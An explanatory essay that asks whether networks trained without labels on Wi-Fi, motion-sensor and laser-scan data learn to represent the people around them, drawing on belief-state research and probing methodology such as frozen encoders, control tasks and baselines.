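# Can a system trained only on sensor data learn to represent the humans around it?

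## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Machine-learning models can learn from recordings that have no text or labels attached, such as photographs without captions, laser scans from the roof of a car, accelerations from a wristwatch, or radio measurements from a router. Researchers train such models mostly to save labour, because a model that has already learned the patterns in one kind of recording needs far fewer hand-labelled examples for later tasks. People appear in many of these recordings or affect what the sensors measure. Whether leaving out text and labels makes much difference to what a system can tell about humans therefore matters both to people who want to understand such a system and to those who want to build one that can tell very little about them.

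Wi-Fi makes a useful first case because a Wi-Fi recording looks nothing like a person. *AM-FM* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained on radio measurements from eleven homes with a total of 26 residents aged 5 to 65. As smart speakers, plugs and cameras exchanged their ordinary traffic with a router, software logged day and night how each signal had changed on its way through the rooms, producing more than 439 days of recordings. The network was given short stretches of recording with a tenth of the time blocks and a tenth of the frequency bands blanked out, and was trained to output the complete signal. (The training had two other parts, described below.) Residents could note in a spreadsheet when they went out or slept, but these notes weren't used in training. The network received no labels, text or pictures indicating that people exist, but the residents were walking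 and breathing in the path of the signals it was trained on.

Suppose the network gets good at filling the gaps. What would it mean to say that it represents the residents?

### From readings to embeddings

Sensor data are readings that a device records, such as pixels, radio measurements or accelerations, with no text or labels written by people. In Wi-Fi sensing, the readings are called channel state information (CSI). A Wi-Fi transmitter spreads its signal over many narrow frequencies, and the receiver measures how the signal changed on the way at each frequency. *A Tutorial-cum-Survey on Self-Supervised Learning for Wi-Fi Sensing* (Radwan, Yildirim and colleagues, 2025) explains that the signal bounces off and bends around walls, furniture and bodies, so it reaches the receiver along several paths. When somebody crosses the room, some of these paths change, and the signal's strength rises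 and falls differently on different frequencies. Zhu and colleagues put the rhythm of these changes at 0.2 to 0.5 cycles per second for breathing, 1 to 2 for walking and 2 to 5 for gestures.

An encoder is the part of a model that turns a stretch of sensor data into a list of numbers, called an embedding. For example, the Wi-Fi encoder in *CSI-JEPA* (Luo, Li and Liu, 2026) takes in signal strength at 500 moments for each of 232 combinations of frequency and antenna pair, or 116,000 numbers in total. It divides this grid into 580 small rectangles, computes a list of 256 numbers for each, and averages the lists into a single embedding of 256 numbers. Nobody assigns a meaning to any of these numbers. If the embedding represents the fact that someone is in the kitchen, it may do so as a pattern spread over many of them.

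To find out what information an embedding carries, researchers usually freeze the encoder (stop changing its weights) and train a small classifier, called a probe, on its embeddings with labelled examples. Without freezing, training on the labels would change the encoder too, and researchers couldn't tell what it had learned before.

Researchers often evaluate such a classifier by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.9 means that if we pair a stretch of recording from an hour when someone was home with one from an hour when the house was empty, the classifier gives the occupied stretch the higher score in nine out of ten such pairs. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For homes, AUROC is less misleading than accuracy. If a house is empty for one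 hour in twenty, a classifier that always outputs "occupied" is right 95% of the time, but its AUROC is 0.5.

### Training without labels

In supervised learning, a person attaches an answer to each recording, and training moves the model's output towards that answer. Self-supervised learning takes the answer from the data itself. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (Balestriero, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2023) calls the task of predicting this answer a pretext task. Developers use the task to train an encoder and rarely need the predictions themselves, such as the missing second of a Wi-Fi recording. Three kinds of pretext task are common, and *From Alignment to Prediction* (Dutta, Vyas and Roy, 2026) sorts the field by them.

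- Reconstruction: the developer hides or damages part of a recording, and the encoder, together with a second network called a decoder, learns to output the original readings.
- Matching: the developer makes two altered copies of one recording, for instance by adding noise to one and shifting the other in time, and the encoder learns to give both copies nearly the same embedding.
- Embedding prediction: the encoder processes the visible part of a recording, and a small predictor network learns to compute from the result the embedding of the hidden part, without ever producing the hidden readings. Models of this type often carry the name JEPA, for joint-embedding predictive architecture.

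Let f be the encoder, d the decoder, and x the recording. Reconstruction makes ‖x − d(f(x′))‖² small, where x′ is the damaged copy. Matching makes ‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖² small, where x₁ and x₂ are the two altered copies. Embedding prediction makes ‖g(f(v)) − f̄(h)‖² small, where v is the visible part, h the hidden part, g the predictor, and f̄ a slowly changing copy of the encoder that supplies the target.

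An encoder that gives every recording the same embedding scores perfectly on the formulas for both matching and embedding prediction, but it is useless because its embeddings can't distinguish one recording from another. Developers call this collapse. Reconstruction has no such solution. In matching, developers prevent collapse either by training the encoder to give different recordings dissimilar embeddings or by adding a term that rewards variation across a batch of recordings. *Self-Soupervision* (2026) treats these as separate families of methods. In embedding prediction, the usual safeguard is the copy f̄, which follows f only as a running average, so no training step can directly pull the target towards the prediction.

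The borders between the three families are a matter of convention. *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction* (Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) works with two families, and many models mix objectives. The AM-FM network, for example, combined reconstruction, matching and an objective about rhythm, though Luo and colleagues used embedding prediction alone.

### What "represent" can mean

Someone who says that the home network represents the residents may have any of three claims in mind.

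The claim that a network represents the residents can mean three things. The first is that information about them is decodable, meaning a probe can read it out of the embeddings. The second is that the network learned this information, meaning training put it there. The third is that the network uses it, meaning its predictions would change if the information changed.

People often confuse whether an embedding contains information about people, whether the network learned that information, and whether the network uses it. A classifier can find a face in a photograph, though the photograph has not learned what a face is and does not use it. Similarly, radio readings change when somebody walks past, and an encoder with random weights passes some of that change along, so a probe may succeed on an untrained encoder. This is why researchers like Zhu and colleagues compare the trained encoder with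 an untrained one. Learning does not guarantee use either. Training might leave a trace of who lives in a home as a by-product of something else, and the part of the network that fills the gaps might not use it. To show use, researchers have to alter the relevant part of the embedding and check whether the network's predictions change.

The question must also specify what the network represents about a person. The least demanding option is presence, which includes how many people there are and where they are. Even presence is not simple to represent, because dogs, robot vacuum cleaners and fans also disturb Wi-Fi signals. CSI-Bench, the public set of labelled Wi-Fi recordings on which both Wi-Fi teams tested their encoders, has a separate task for distinguishing human motion from other motion.

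The next level covers identity and traits, for example that the person in the hallway is the grandmother and not the grandson, or that she is old or short of breath. Activity is a further level, with layers of its own. Bian, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Foundation Models Defining A New Era In Sensor-based Human Activity Recognition* that gestures are parts of actions and actions are parts of routines, with fuzzy boundaries, so "reaching", "making tea" and "having breakfast" can all correctly describe the same minute.

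The most demanding level is representing intentions and beliefs. Suppose a resident walks to the fridge to fetch milk, not knowing that her flatmate finished it an hour ago. A network might represent that she is walking, and even that people who walk this way in the morning usually stop at the fridge. To represent her belief, it would have to encode that she thinks there is milk in the fridge, and keep this separate from the fact that there is none. A human model is a representation that predicts what people do, want or believe, and not only whether they are present. A network can have a partial human model, since predicting the next few steps of a walk already goes beyond detecting that somebody is in the room.

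Existing tests cover these levels very unevenly. Luo and colleagues used seven CSI-Bench tasks, which concern falls, breathing, the source of motion, the room a person is in, their distance from the device, their activity and their identity. None concerns what a person wants or thinks. Bian and colleagues include "internal states" among the things that sensor-based recognition tries to infer, but the states they mention are physiological and affective.

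The three claims apply separately at each level. In the same network, presence might be learned and used, while identity is only decodable and belief is absent. With three claims and four levels, "the network represents the residents" can mean twelve different things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

### People recorded, people traced, people removed

What a network can learn about humans also depends on how humans got into its data, and three cases need separate names.

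In data with people recorded, people are what the sensor picks up. Examples include street photographs and signals from wearables. *SensorFM* (Liu and McDuff, 2026) describes a model trained on more than one trillion minutes of wearable readings from five million people, and every one of those minutes is a reading of somebody's body or its movements. Wi-Fi is closer to a borderline case, because the receiver measures the whole room and a body is only one of the things that affect the result. It still counts as data with people recorded because the body itself reflects the signal, much as it reflects light into a camera.

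In data with people traced, people affect what the sensor measures but are not recorded themselves. For example, an electricity meter's readings rise when someone switches on a kettle. A satellite image may be too coarse to show a person but still show roads, fields and lit cities.

Finally, some data are "people removed", meaning that someone has filtered people out of them. A developer might run a person detector over a photo collection and delete every picture in which it finds someone, or keep only the hours of a Wi-Fi recording when everyone was out. How much information about people this removes depends on the filter and on what stays behind. A photograph of an empty kitchen, for example, still shows chairs at the height of a human knee.

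### The human input that remains

"No labels" means that one kind of human input is absent. Several other kinds remain, and the Wi-Fi researchers describe theirs openly.

People choose where to put the sensors. The AM-FM recordings come from homes, each with six to nine devices running at once. Their placement depended on the space and on what the residents could manage. A router in an unstaffed warehouse would have recorded the same type of data, but with almost no people in it.

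People also choose which devices and recordings to keep. Before collecting the main recordings, Zhu and colleagues tested each candidate device with short recordings of an empty room and of a room with someone moving in it. They dropped devices that showed motion-like patterns in the empty room or whose signal didn't change reliably when someone moved. They had good technical reasons, but this selected for sensors that respond to humans. Luo and colleagues trained on roughly 151,000 windows from the training portions of the seven CSI-Bench tasks, without using the labels. Researchers had made those recordings to capture human presence and behaviour, and for the fall task they had participants walk, sit, lie down and fall. Milder choices of this sort are routine. *Scale What Counts, Mask What Matters* (2025) stresses that Wi-Fi recordings for reconstruction training should be free of artifacts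 that could mislead the model, which requires someone to decide what counts as an artifact.

People also choose the objective, and that choice can bring in knowledge about people without any label. According to Van Assel and colleagues, a supervised developer specifies what is informative in the data, whereas a self-supervised developer specifies what is uninformative. In matching, the developer does this by choosing the alterations. The AM-FM team picked nine, including added noise, changes in signal strength and shifts in time, to imitate the faults of real hardware while preserving the pattern of the activity. A developer who instead shuffled the moments of each recording would train the encoder to ignore the rhythms of walking and breathing. The team also added an objective to make the encoder sensitive to the rhythms of human activity. From each stretch of recording, the network learned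 to predict the autocorrelation of the signal's energy, which measures how closely the energy at one moment resembles the energy a little later.

The choice of what to hide also matters. Luo and colleagues scored each region of a recording by how strongly the signal changed there over time and between neighbouring frequencies, and mostly hid regions with high scores. In a home, a moving body often causes such changes. *JEPA Learns What the Mask Leaves Unrecoverable* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) gives a general argument for why this choice should matter. Embedding prediction rewards an encoder only for keeping what helps to predict the hidden part. If simple interpolation from the surroundings already does that, the encoder has no need to learn anything about the content. Applied to Wi-Fi, the argument would be that interpolation can fill a gap of a few hundredths of a second in the recording of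 a walk, but a gap of two seconds spans several steps, and filling it requires something like the rhythm of the gait. This extension to radio is a guess. Xie and Alanwar developed their account on images and video, and they report a third type of data for which it does not hold.

None of these choices provides labels for people or their activities, so the networks did learn without labels. But the choices limit how far the results generalize. People selected the recordings for their sensitivity to people and designed the training objective around human rhythms, which gave the networks a good deal of help. If a network trained this way learned about the residents, that would not show whether a network trained on whatever an arbitrary router logged would have learned the same.

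## Why predicting sensor readings can require tracking people

Training a network to fill gaps in Wi-Fi recordings rewards it only for predicting the missing readings accurately. If it comes to represent the residents, that is probably because information about them makes the readings easier to predict.

People cause part of the variation in sensor readings, because their bodies reflect signals and set off motion sensors. They also tend to stay in the same state for a while, so someone who is in the kitchen now will probably still be there a second from now. Past readings therefore contain information about where people are, and their locations affect future readings. A predictor that discards this information will do worse on average than one that keeps it.

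The argument holds only if occupancy persists over time. If it changed at random every second, knowing that someone was in the kitchen a second ago would be useless. The sensors must also be imperfect, because if the latest reading always showed exactly who was where and what they were doing, earlier readings would not improve predictions.

### The belief over a hidden state

Let the state sₜ be everything about the home at step t that affects present and later readings, such as who is in which room, and let xₜ be the reading at that step. Suppose that the next state depends, with some randomness, only on the current state, and that each reading depends only on the state at that moment. This is a hidden Markov model, called "hidden" because the predictor receives the readings but never the states.

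The most that a predictor can extract from the readings so far is a probability for each possible state:

bₜ(s) = P(sₜ = s | x₁, …, xₜ)

Researchers call this list of probabilities a belief state, or belief for short. The term refers to the predictor's estimate of what is happening in the home, not to anything a resident believes.

A new reading changes the belief in two steps. The predictor first allows for what may have changed in the home since the last reading, and then gives more weight to the states that make the new reading likely:

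b⁻ₜ₊₁(s′) = Σₛ P(s′ | s) · bₜ(s)

bₜ₊₁(s′) ∝ P(xₜ₊₁ | s′) · b⁻ₜ₊₁(s′)

(The sign ∝ means that the predictor rescales the results so that they add up to 1.) The probability of any sequence of future readings then follows from the belief:

P(xₜ₊₁, xₜ₊₂, … | x₁, …, xₜ) = Σₛ bₜ(s) · P(xₜ₊₁, xₜ₊₂, … | sₜ = s)

On the right-hand side, the past readings appear only inside bₜ. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic because predictions made from it are as good as predictions made from the original readings. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) gives the same formula in matrix form and adds that two histories with nearly the same belief must lead to similar predictions.

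This argument shows that an optimal predictor must treat two histories differently whenever they lead to different futures. It doesn't prove that a real network will calculate bₜ.

### A room with one motion sensor

In a simple example, a room is either occupied or empty, and it stays that way from one step to the next with probability 0.95. A motion sensor fires with probability 0.02 if the room is empty and only 0.6 if it is occupied, because people sometimes sit still. At the start, both states are equally likely.

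Suppose the sensor is silent at the first reading. The probability that the room was occupied and the sensor silent is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, and the probability that the room was empty and the sensor silent is 0.5 × 0.98 = 0.49. The probability that the room was occupied, given the silence, is therefore 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.49) = 0.29.

Now suppose the sensor fires first and then is silent. The firing raises the belief to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.01) = 0.97. Somebody may have left or come in before the next reading, so the belief falls to 0.97 × 0.95 + 0.03 × 0.05 = 0.92. The silence then lowers it to (0.92 × 0.4) / (0.92 × 0.4 + 0.08 × 0.98) = 0.83.

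To predict the next reading, the predictor allows for one more possible change and takes a weighted average of the two firing rates. After silence alone, the probability that the sensor fires next is 0.31 × 0.6 + 0.69 × 0.02 = 0.20. After a firing and a silence, it is 0.79 × 0.6 + 0.21 × 0.02 = 0.48.

| | Silence only | Firing, then silence |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in occupancy after the latest reading | 0.29 | 0.83 |
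| The same belief one step later, before a new reading | 0.31 | 0.79 |
| Chance that the sensor fires next | 20% | 48% |

The latest reading is the same in both columns, so a predictor that uses only that reading must give both the same probability. To do better, it must retain information that amounts to "someone was here a moment ago and has probably not left", even though the sensor isn't currently detecting anyone. If the sensor stays silent for two more steps, the probability that someone is there falls from 0.83 to 0.61 and then to 0.38.

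We can measure how much this memory improves predictions by how much it reduces uncertainty about the next reading. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, and an event with probability p has H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits. Without any history, the chance of a firing is 31%, and the uncertainty is 0.89 bits. A predictor that knew whether the room was currently occupied would put the chance at 57% for an occupied room and 5% for an empty one, with an average uncertainty of 0.63 bits. A predictor that had only past readings could not do better on average, because the past affects the future only through the current state. Tracking the person can therefore reduce the uncertainty by at most 0.26 bits per reading, or 29%.

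A crude predictor achieves a good part of this reduction in uncertainty. Using only the last reading lowers the uncertainty to 0.81 bits, and using the last two lowers it to 0.75 bits. Good predictions alone are therefore weak evidence that a network tracks anything, since it may just be using the last few readings.

### Networks that keep a belief

Researchers have tested whether trained networks come close to the ideal predictor. Most of these tests use artificial sequences of letters or digits, where researchers can calculate the correct belief at every step. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next symbol in sequences generated by hidden Markov models with three to five states.

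One of these models, called Mess3, has three hidden states and emits the letters A, B and C. A belief over three states is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. The beliefs that Mess3 can produce form a fractal inside this triangle. At each position in the sequence, the researchers recorded the network's activations, the 64 numbers it computes there, and fitted a linear map from them to the correct belief. The map recovered the fractal. The fractal emerged gradually during training, so the network's architecture alone did not produce it. It also appeared when the researchers fitted the map on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they fitted the map to beliefs shuffled among the inputs, it sent every input to the middle of the triangle.

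In Mess3, the belief and the probabilities of the next letter contain the same information, so this result doesn't show which of them the network represents. Shai and colleagues also tested a process where the two differ, Random-Random-XOR. It emits two random bits and then a third that depends on whether the two were equal, and many of its 36 beliefs give the same probabilities for the next bit. Distances between the network's activations closely matched distances between the correct beliefs (R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), but matched distances between next-bit probabilities much less well (0.31). They suggest that a network trained only on the next symbol keeps the extra distinctions because dropping them could make its predictions worse several symbols later. The researchers found the whole belief only when they combined all the layers, so a probe that reads one layer can miss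 a belief that the network has.

The theoretical argument for this is stronger for recurrent networks than for transformers. A recurrent network can't look back at earlier inputs, so its fixed-size memory must hold whatever it needs for later predictions. A transformer can look back at its whole input at every step. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) credits Shai and colleagues with showing that a transformer that minimizes its prediction error must represent the probabilities of the entire future. But Shai and colleagues call the implication for transformers "much less obvious" and treat it as a hypothesis that their results support. They describe a transformer with weights set by hand that solves Random-Random-XOR perfectly without a linearly readable belief, so the finding that trained networks do store beliefs in this form is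 empirical.

Shai and colleagues showed that the belief can be decoded and that it results from training, but they did not test whether the network uses it. Two follow-ups from 2026 tested this by changing the belief inside a network and observing its predictions.

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested six already trained language models of up to nine billion parameters. They gave each model sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them newly designed, with no further training. Linear maps from the activations recovered beliefs about the hidden state with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99. When the researchers shifted the activations towards a different belief, the model's predictions changed to match it, while inserting a random belief had no such effect. The high R² values somewhat overstate how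 well the models track beliefs, because even on sequences with no memory, linear maps did surprisingly well at recovering beliefs calculated from the last few letters, presumably because the activations retain those letters. The better evidence is that on most processes the maps did better still when the sequence had real long-range structure. The study shows that large networks can track hidden states, but since these models had learned from text, it doesn't show that they would learn to do so from sensor data alone.

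A home usually has several people who react to one another. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on the joint behaviour of simple simulated agents that each receive the other's output as input. The networks kept a separate belief about each agent, and linear maps recovered these beliefs with an R² of at least 0.992. When the researchers replaced the belief about one agent with a belief from another sequence, the network's prediction moved about 98% of the way to the one the new belief implies. Such edits worked poorly for some of the other processes they tried.

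All of these networks take symbols as input. An older experiment, *Deep Tracking* (Ondrúška and Posner, 2016), is closer to a sensor in a street. It simulated a robot with a laser scanner among two to twelve moving circles, which stood in for a crowd of people and often blocked one another from view. A small recurrent network received only the visible parts of the scene and learned to predict later scans. It learned to continue an object's path while the object was completely out of sight, almost as well as a network that had the full scene as its training target. The current scan contains no information about where a fully hidden object is, so the network has to predict the position from memory, and its success is itself good evidence that it uses what it stores.

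In *End-to-End Tracking and Semantic Segmentation Using Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ondrúška, Dequaire and colleagues, 2016), the same group next trained a larger network on real, unlabelled scans from a busy road junction. They then used a small labelled set to teach it to distinguish classes such as pedestrians, cyclists and cars. They expected this to work because the classes differ in shape and movement, which the network must capture to predict where things will be. By the same argument as for hidden states, training the network to predict can lead it to separate pedestrians from cars before people supply the labels.

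### When the gain is too small

In the motion-sensor example, the person accounts for up to 29% of the uncertainty. Suppose instead that the sensor is one of a hundred channels and that the other 99 follow a noisy heating system. Tracking the person still lowers the error by at most 0.26 bits per step, while a good model of the heating might lower it by twenty. A network that lacks the capacity to model both lowers its error far more by modelling the heating.

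Shai and colleagues expect that for realistic data, such as language, a full belief would need more dimensions than a transformer has, so the network would have to compress it and lose some information. Even on simple processes, large models fall short of the ideal. Balcells and colleagues compared their language models with predictors that were given the process but only the last k letters. For one of the larger models, the median match was a predictor given about three to five letters, depending on the family of processes. The smallest model did no better than a predictor given only the last letter on 10 of the 20 processes in two of the families.

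Tracking several people may take less capacity than it seems, though. The number of dimensions needed grows exponentially with the number of agents if a system holds a single belief over all combinations of their states, but only linearly if it holds a separate belief about each agent. In one of Ehrlich and colleagues' set-ups, five agents need 40 dimensions with separate beliefs and 59,048 with a single joint belief. In tests with three to five agents, the trained networks came close to the solution with separate beliefs. But this advantage can disappear when the data leave out what one agent does. In another set-up, the ideal belief needed 8 dimensions with both agents visible and about 22 with one missing, and the trained networks also spread their activations over more dimensions. A sensor that covers only one of two flatmates might similarly make both harder to represent, although these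 studies did not test that on people.

### When the objective discards the signal

The argument assumes that memory helps the system meet its training objective, but for many objectives it doesn't. Ondrúška and Posner point out that if they had trained their network to output the currently visible part of the scene, it would just have learned to copy its input. They therefore blanked out the input for several steps and trained the network to predict what would be visible during that time. To predict this correctly, the network had to keep simulating the objects while it received no input. Xie and Alanwar make a similar argument about gaps that interpolation can fill.

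A matching objective can even train an encoder to discard information about people. Suppose the encoder is trained to give nearly the same embedding to two recordings made an hour apart in the same home. Because people may come and go during that hour while the walls stay the same, the encoder would learn to represent the home and ignore who is in it, however strongly the people affect the signal.

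### When the hidden state isn't human

Suppose the network does track the hidden state of the room. Nothing in the training data says that this state is a person. Replace the resident with a cat that enters and leaves as often and sets off the sensor with the same probability of 0.6. The readings then have exactly the same distribution, so training on them would produce the same kind of network. It would represent "something that moves is here", and no amount of data from this sensor would make it more specific. (Telling people from pets in real homes depends on signals in which they differ, such as breathing rhythms.)

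The best predictor has to distinguish two situations exactly when they lead to different probabilities for future readings. A second sensor on the door handle would let it distinguish most residents from most cats. In principle, even a resident's beliefs can matter for predicting a motion sensor's readings, because a resident who thinks there is milk in the fridge walks to the kitchen, while one who knows it's gone may walk to the front door. But beliefs matter rarely and only slightly, which makes the problem of small gains much worse.

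Unlabelled data also don't determine how a network divides up what it has learned. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) studied methods that aim to give each factor behind the data, such as the size or position of an object, its own part of the embedding. They proved that this is impossible without further assumptions about the model and the data. For example, suppose a person's height z₁ and distance z₂ vary independently, and both follow a standard bell curve. Then (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2 are also independent and follow the same bell curves. A model built on these mixtures can generate the same recordings as a model built on height and distance, so we can't choose between the models from the recordings alone. Locatello and colleagues proved that such mixtures exist for any set of two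 or more independent continuous factors.

They also trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven sets of images. The random starting point and the settings affected the results more than the choice of method, and they found no way to pick out the good models without labels. They think the task may still be possible in practice, since real data may have structure that a suitable model can exploit. They also mention that known relations between successive recordings, as in video, can help.

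The theorem is a smaller problem for representing people than a cat that produces the same readings as a person. A probe trained on labelled examples can still separate height from distance when an embedding mixes them, but it can't tell that cat from a person.

Ehrlich and colleagues proved that any process with two streams of output can be described as two agents reacting to each other. So even a clean split of a network's activations into two interacting parts does not by itself show that the data came from two people, or from anything alive.

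### How much a few frames can reveal

So far, the network has had plenty of data, but people also disagree about how much an ideal reasoner could infer from very little. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008) tells a story in which stars begin to flicker, one bit per second. After a month and a half, the 4.2 million bits form a grid of 512 by 256 cells, and another grid arrives every ten years. A civilization of brilliant people works out that the first few grids show objects in a world with extra dimensions, and infers that world's physics well enough to predict the fifth grid almost exactly.

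He argues that people underestimate how much information sensory data contain. He accepts that there are limits, since one more bit can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining probability, and a bit uncorrelated with some quantity reveals nothing about it. But he sets the upper limit at Solomonoff induction, an idealized procedure that considers every computable hypothesis, favours the simple ones and updates on all the data, and he thinks human scientists fall far short of it. He claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple, though perhaps not as its leading one.

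In 2023 a computational physicist who writes as titotal replied with *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* He grants that the first frames reveal a great deal. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, points near its centre shift more than points near its edges, and patterns vanish on one side as new ones appear on the other. This could be enough to infer a solid object in three dimensions, and a third frame could reveal acceleration. After that, he argues, each new frame mostly repeats the earlier ones, so the amount of new information falls quickly.

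Titotal's main objection is that other theories explain a falling apple equally well. The apple would fall in the same way if the camera were in an accelerating spaceship, or if the ground simply pulled on everything with a constant force. The Newtonian explanation needs an enormous mass somewhere off screen, which looks more extravagant to someone who has seen only apples. Two apples that fall side by side don't visibly move towards each other, which even counts against the idea that masses attract. By his figures, the attraction between them is about ten billion times weaker than the push of a light breeze, and physicists measured such forces only with equipment built to isolate them. The two pictures he shows, of an apple and of grass, are also computer graphics, made with software that contains neither theory of gravity.

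titotal argues against the view that a few frames would make these theories probable, but Yudkowsky wrote only that general relativity would be under consideration. That weaker claim may well be true, but a reasoner who considers every computable hypothesis would consider general relativity before seeing any frames. titotal has the better argument against the stronger claim. The fact that the laws of physics fit into far fewer bits than a photograph contains doesn't support that claim, because most of the photograph's bits have no bearing on which law is right.

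For models of people, that last point matters more than the number of frames. The Wi-Fi network from the previous section had plenty of data, but it can learn about a property of the residents only from readings that vary with that property. We can also infer little about such a network from Yudkowsky's upper bound, because ordinary training doesn't search anything close to the space of all computable hypotheses. Even his fictional scientists need far more data to understand minds than to understand physics. They work out the physics from a handful of grids, but they begin to work out the aliens' psychology only millennia later, after watching the aliens move objects and try to teach a word for "rock".

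## How to test whether a trained model represents people

Suppose a team has trained a Wi-Fi encoder on unlabelled recordings from homes and wants to know whether it represents the residents. A good test has eight steps, each guarding against a particular mistake.

1. Name the property and its level. "People" is too vague for a classifier to predict, but "at least one person is at home, awake or asleep" is not. A team that leaves this open easily ends up testing for motion, which is simpler to label, and then counts a home with a sleeping resident as empty.
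2. Collect labels for the test and keep them away from the encoder. If labels help to decide which recordings the encoder trains on, or which of ten encoders to keep, it no longer learned from sensor data alone.
3. Freeze the encoder. Otherwise the labels change its weights, and the test partly measures what the labels taught it.
4. Train a simple probe. A powerful one may work out who is home by itself, with little help from the encoder.
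5. Compare the result with baselines. Without them, nobody can tell whether 84% is impressive.
6. Split the data so that the homes, people and dates in the test are new. Otherwise the probe can recognize a home and recall that it was usually occupied.
7. Check for confounds, meaning other things that vary along with the property. People are mostly home at night, so a probe that reads only the time of day will seem to detect them.
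8. Change the embedding and measure what happens to the network's own predictions. A team that leaves this out can show that the information is there and that training put it there, but not that the network uses it.

### Why the probe should be simple

For a yes-or-no property such as occupancy, the usual probe is linear. It multiplies each number in the embedding z by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

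p = σ(w · z + b)

Here w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training the probe changes only w and b.

Researchers deliberately use such a limited probe to test how easily the information can be read. An encoder can keep or lose information about the residents and make it easier or harder to read, but it can't add any to the recording. If S is who is at home, X the recording and f the frozen encoder, then I(S; f(X)) ≤ I(S; X), where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) give the retina as an example in *Use and usability*, a review of how different sciences use the word "representation". The retina's signals contain information about which object a person is looking at, but the brain has to process those signals further before a linear probe could read out the object.

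A powerful probe can do the processing needed to detect people itself. In the extreme case, a deep network trained as a probe on labelled recordings would detect people even if the encoder passed on the raw sensor readings unchanged.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this danger. They trained probes on ELMo, a language model that computes a list of numbers for each word in a sentence, to read out the word's part of speech, such as noun or verb. They then created a control task by assigning each word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, so "dog" might be tagged as a preposition wherever it occurs. Grammar doesn't predict these tags, so the probe has to memorize the tag for each word. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

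| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe scores slightly higher than the linear one on the real tags. But it can also memorize nearly all of the random tags, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Dropout, a popular way to restrain a network by randomly switching off parts of it during training, didn't reliably help. Comparing selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which part of a model ranks higher. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second gave higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0), possibly because a probe can identify individual words more easily from the first.

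The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents control tasks as the remedy for probes that succeed through their own capacity. However, in *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions whether success on random labels must be due to the probe alone. The objection has some force, because each word keeps the same random tag, so the tag depends on the word's identity, which the embedding encodes.

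Control tasks also need adapting for a test on new homes. If a team gives each home an arbitrary label, no probe can predict the label of a home it wasn't trained on, so weak and strong probes both score at chance, 50%. A strong probe can still mislead, because with labelled recordings from enough homes it can learn a general rule for detecting people. A better safeguard is to train the same probe on the embeddings of an untrained encoder. If it scores equally well on those, the probe learned to detect people itself, rather than relying on anything the encoder learned in training.

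Fine-tuning, in which the labels adjust the encoder as well, causes the same problem more directly. *Sense and Learn* (Saeed, Ungureanu and Gfeller, 2020) used Wi-Fi recordings of six people who lay down, fell, walked, ran, sat down, stood up and picked things up in an office. It scored classifiers by F-score, which combines the share of a classifier's detections that are right with the share of actual cases it finds. A perfect score is 1. A linear probe on a frozen autoencoder (a network trained to reproduce its input) reached 0.767. The score rose to 0.898 when the researchers let the labels adjust the encoder's last layer too, so only the 0.767 is evidence of what the network had learned without labels.

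A simple probe, by contrast, can miss information that is there. *Excess Separability* (2026) calls a negative result weak evidence that a property is absent, because the result shows only that a linear probe couldn't read the property at the chosen place in the network.

### What each baseline rules out

A useful classifier has to beat the majority-class baseline, which always outputs the more common answer and needs no sensor data. Balanced accuracy makes this comparison easy. It averages the percentage of occupied periods and the percentage of empty periods that the classifier labels correctly, so a constant answer always scores 50%.

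The next comparison is with the raw signal. If a probe does as well on the readings themselves, or on a simple summary such as how much the signal fluctuates, the encoder has not made the residents any easier to detect. The raw signal also needs a decent classifier, because a linear probe on the 116,000 numbers in a single Wi-Fi recording has so many weights that it may mostly fit noise, and beating it proves little. *When, Not How Much* (2026), which tested six pretrained models on time series such as shop sales and taxi trips, used LightGBM, a strong method based on decision trees, on the raw data. On two of the datasets, the probes beat LightGBM only when the encoder had its pretrained weights.

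Comparing a trained encoder with an untrained one of the same architecture shows how much training added. In an experiment by Saeed and colleagues, a probe on an untrained encoder scored 0.153, about what guessing among seven activities would give. Their best self-supervised encoder, which learned to predict summary statistics of a hidden stretch of signal, scored 0.837, and a network trained entirely with labels scored 0.964. Nearly all of the 0.837 therefore seems to come from training. The fine-tuned results don't support the same conclusion, because the researchers apparently did not fine-tune the untrained encoder, whose score is the same in both comparisons.

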